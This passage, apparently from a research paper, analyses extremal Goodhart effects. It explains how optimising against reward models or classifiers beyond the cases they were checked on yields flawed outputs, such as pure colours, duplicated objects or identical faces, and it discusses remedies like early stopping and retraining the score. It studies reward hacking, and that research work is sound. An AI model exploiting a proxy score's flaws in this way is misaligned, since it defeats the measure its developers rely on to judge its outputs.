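Extremal Goodhart can occur when people have checked a score only on ordinary cases and a search is strong enough to go beyond them. Language models can meet these conditions as well as image generators and robust classifiers, so the same remedies apply to all three: stopping the search early, restricting it, or retraining the score on what it finds.

In Gao and colleagues' formula, if developers retrain the reward model $k$ times at equal distances along the way, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the gold score becomes $d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$. The peak is then $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high. Dual Adversarial Training applies the same idea to classifiers, but its results don't follow this formula. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, it greatly improved the best images but moved the best stopping point only from 13 steps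 to 14.

Other features of long ascent are specific to images and classifiers. Pixel values have limits, so an unchecked ascent can end in pure colours. The log-probability levels off as it approaches zero, its maximum, while a reward model's score usually has no upper limit. Average pooling may favour extra copies of an object. A class label carries no information about realism, whereas human votes on images carry at least some.

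Similar symptoms can also have different causes. HPS probably exaggerates colour because people tend to vote for vivid pictures, while a class score may do so because colour helps separate the classes. Reward training usually changes a generator's weights rather than the pixels, so every image still comes from a network that has learnt from real pictures. This may be why reward training typically produces identical faces and unwanted text when it fails, rather than patches of pure colour.

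The results of long ascent on a classifier are also unusually easy to check, because anyone can see when a dog has three heads. Finding a flaw in a long answer or a plan may take an expert. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for AI alignment and warn that the general problem may be even harder.
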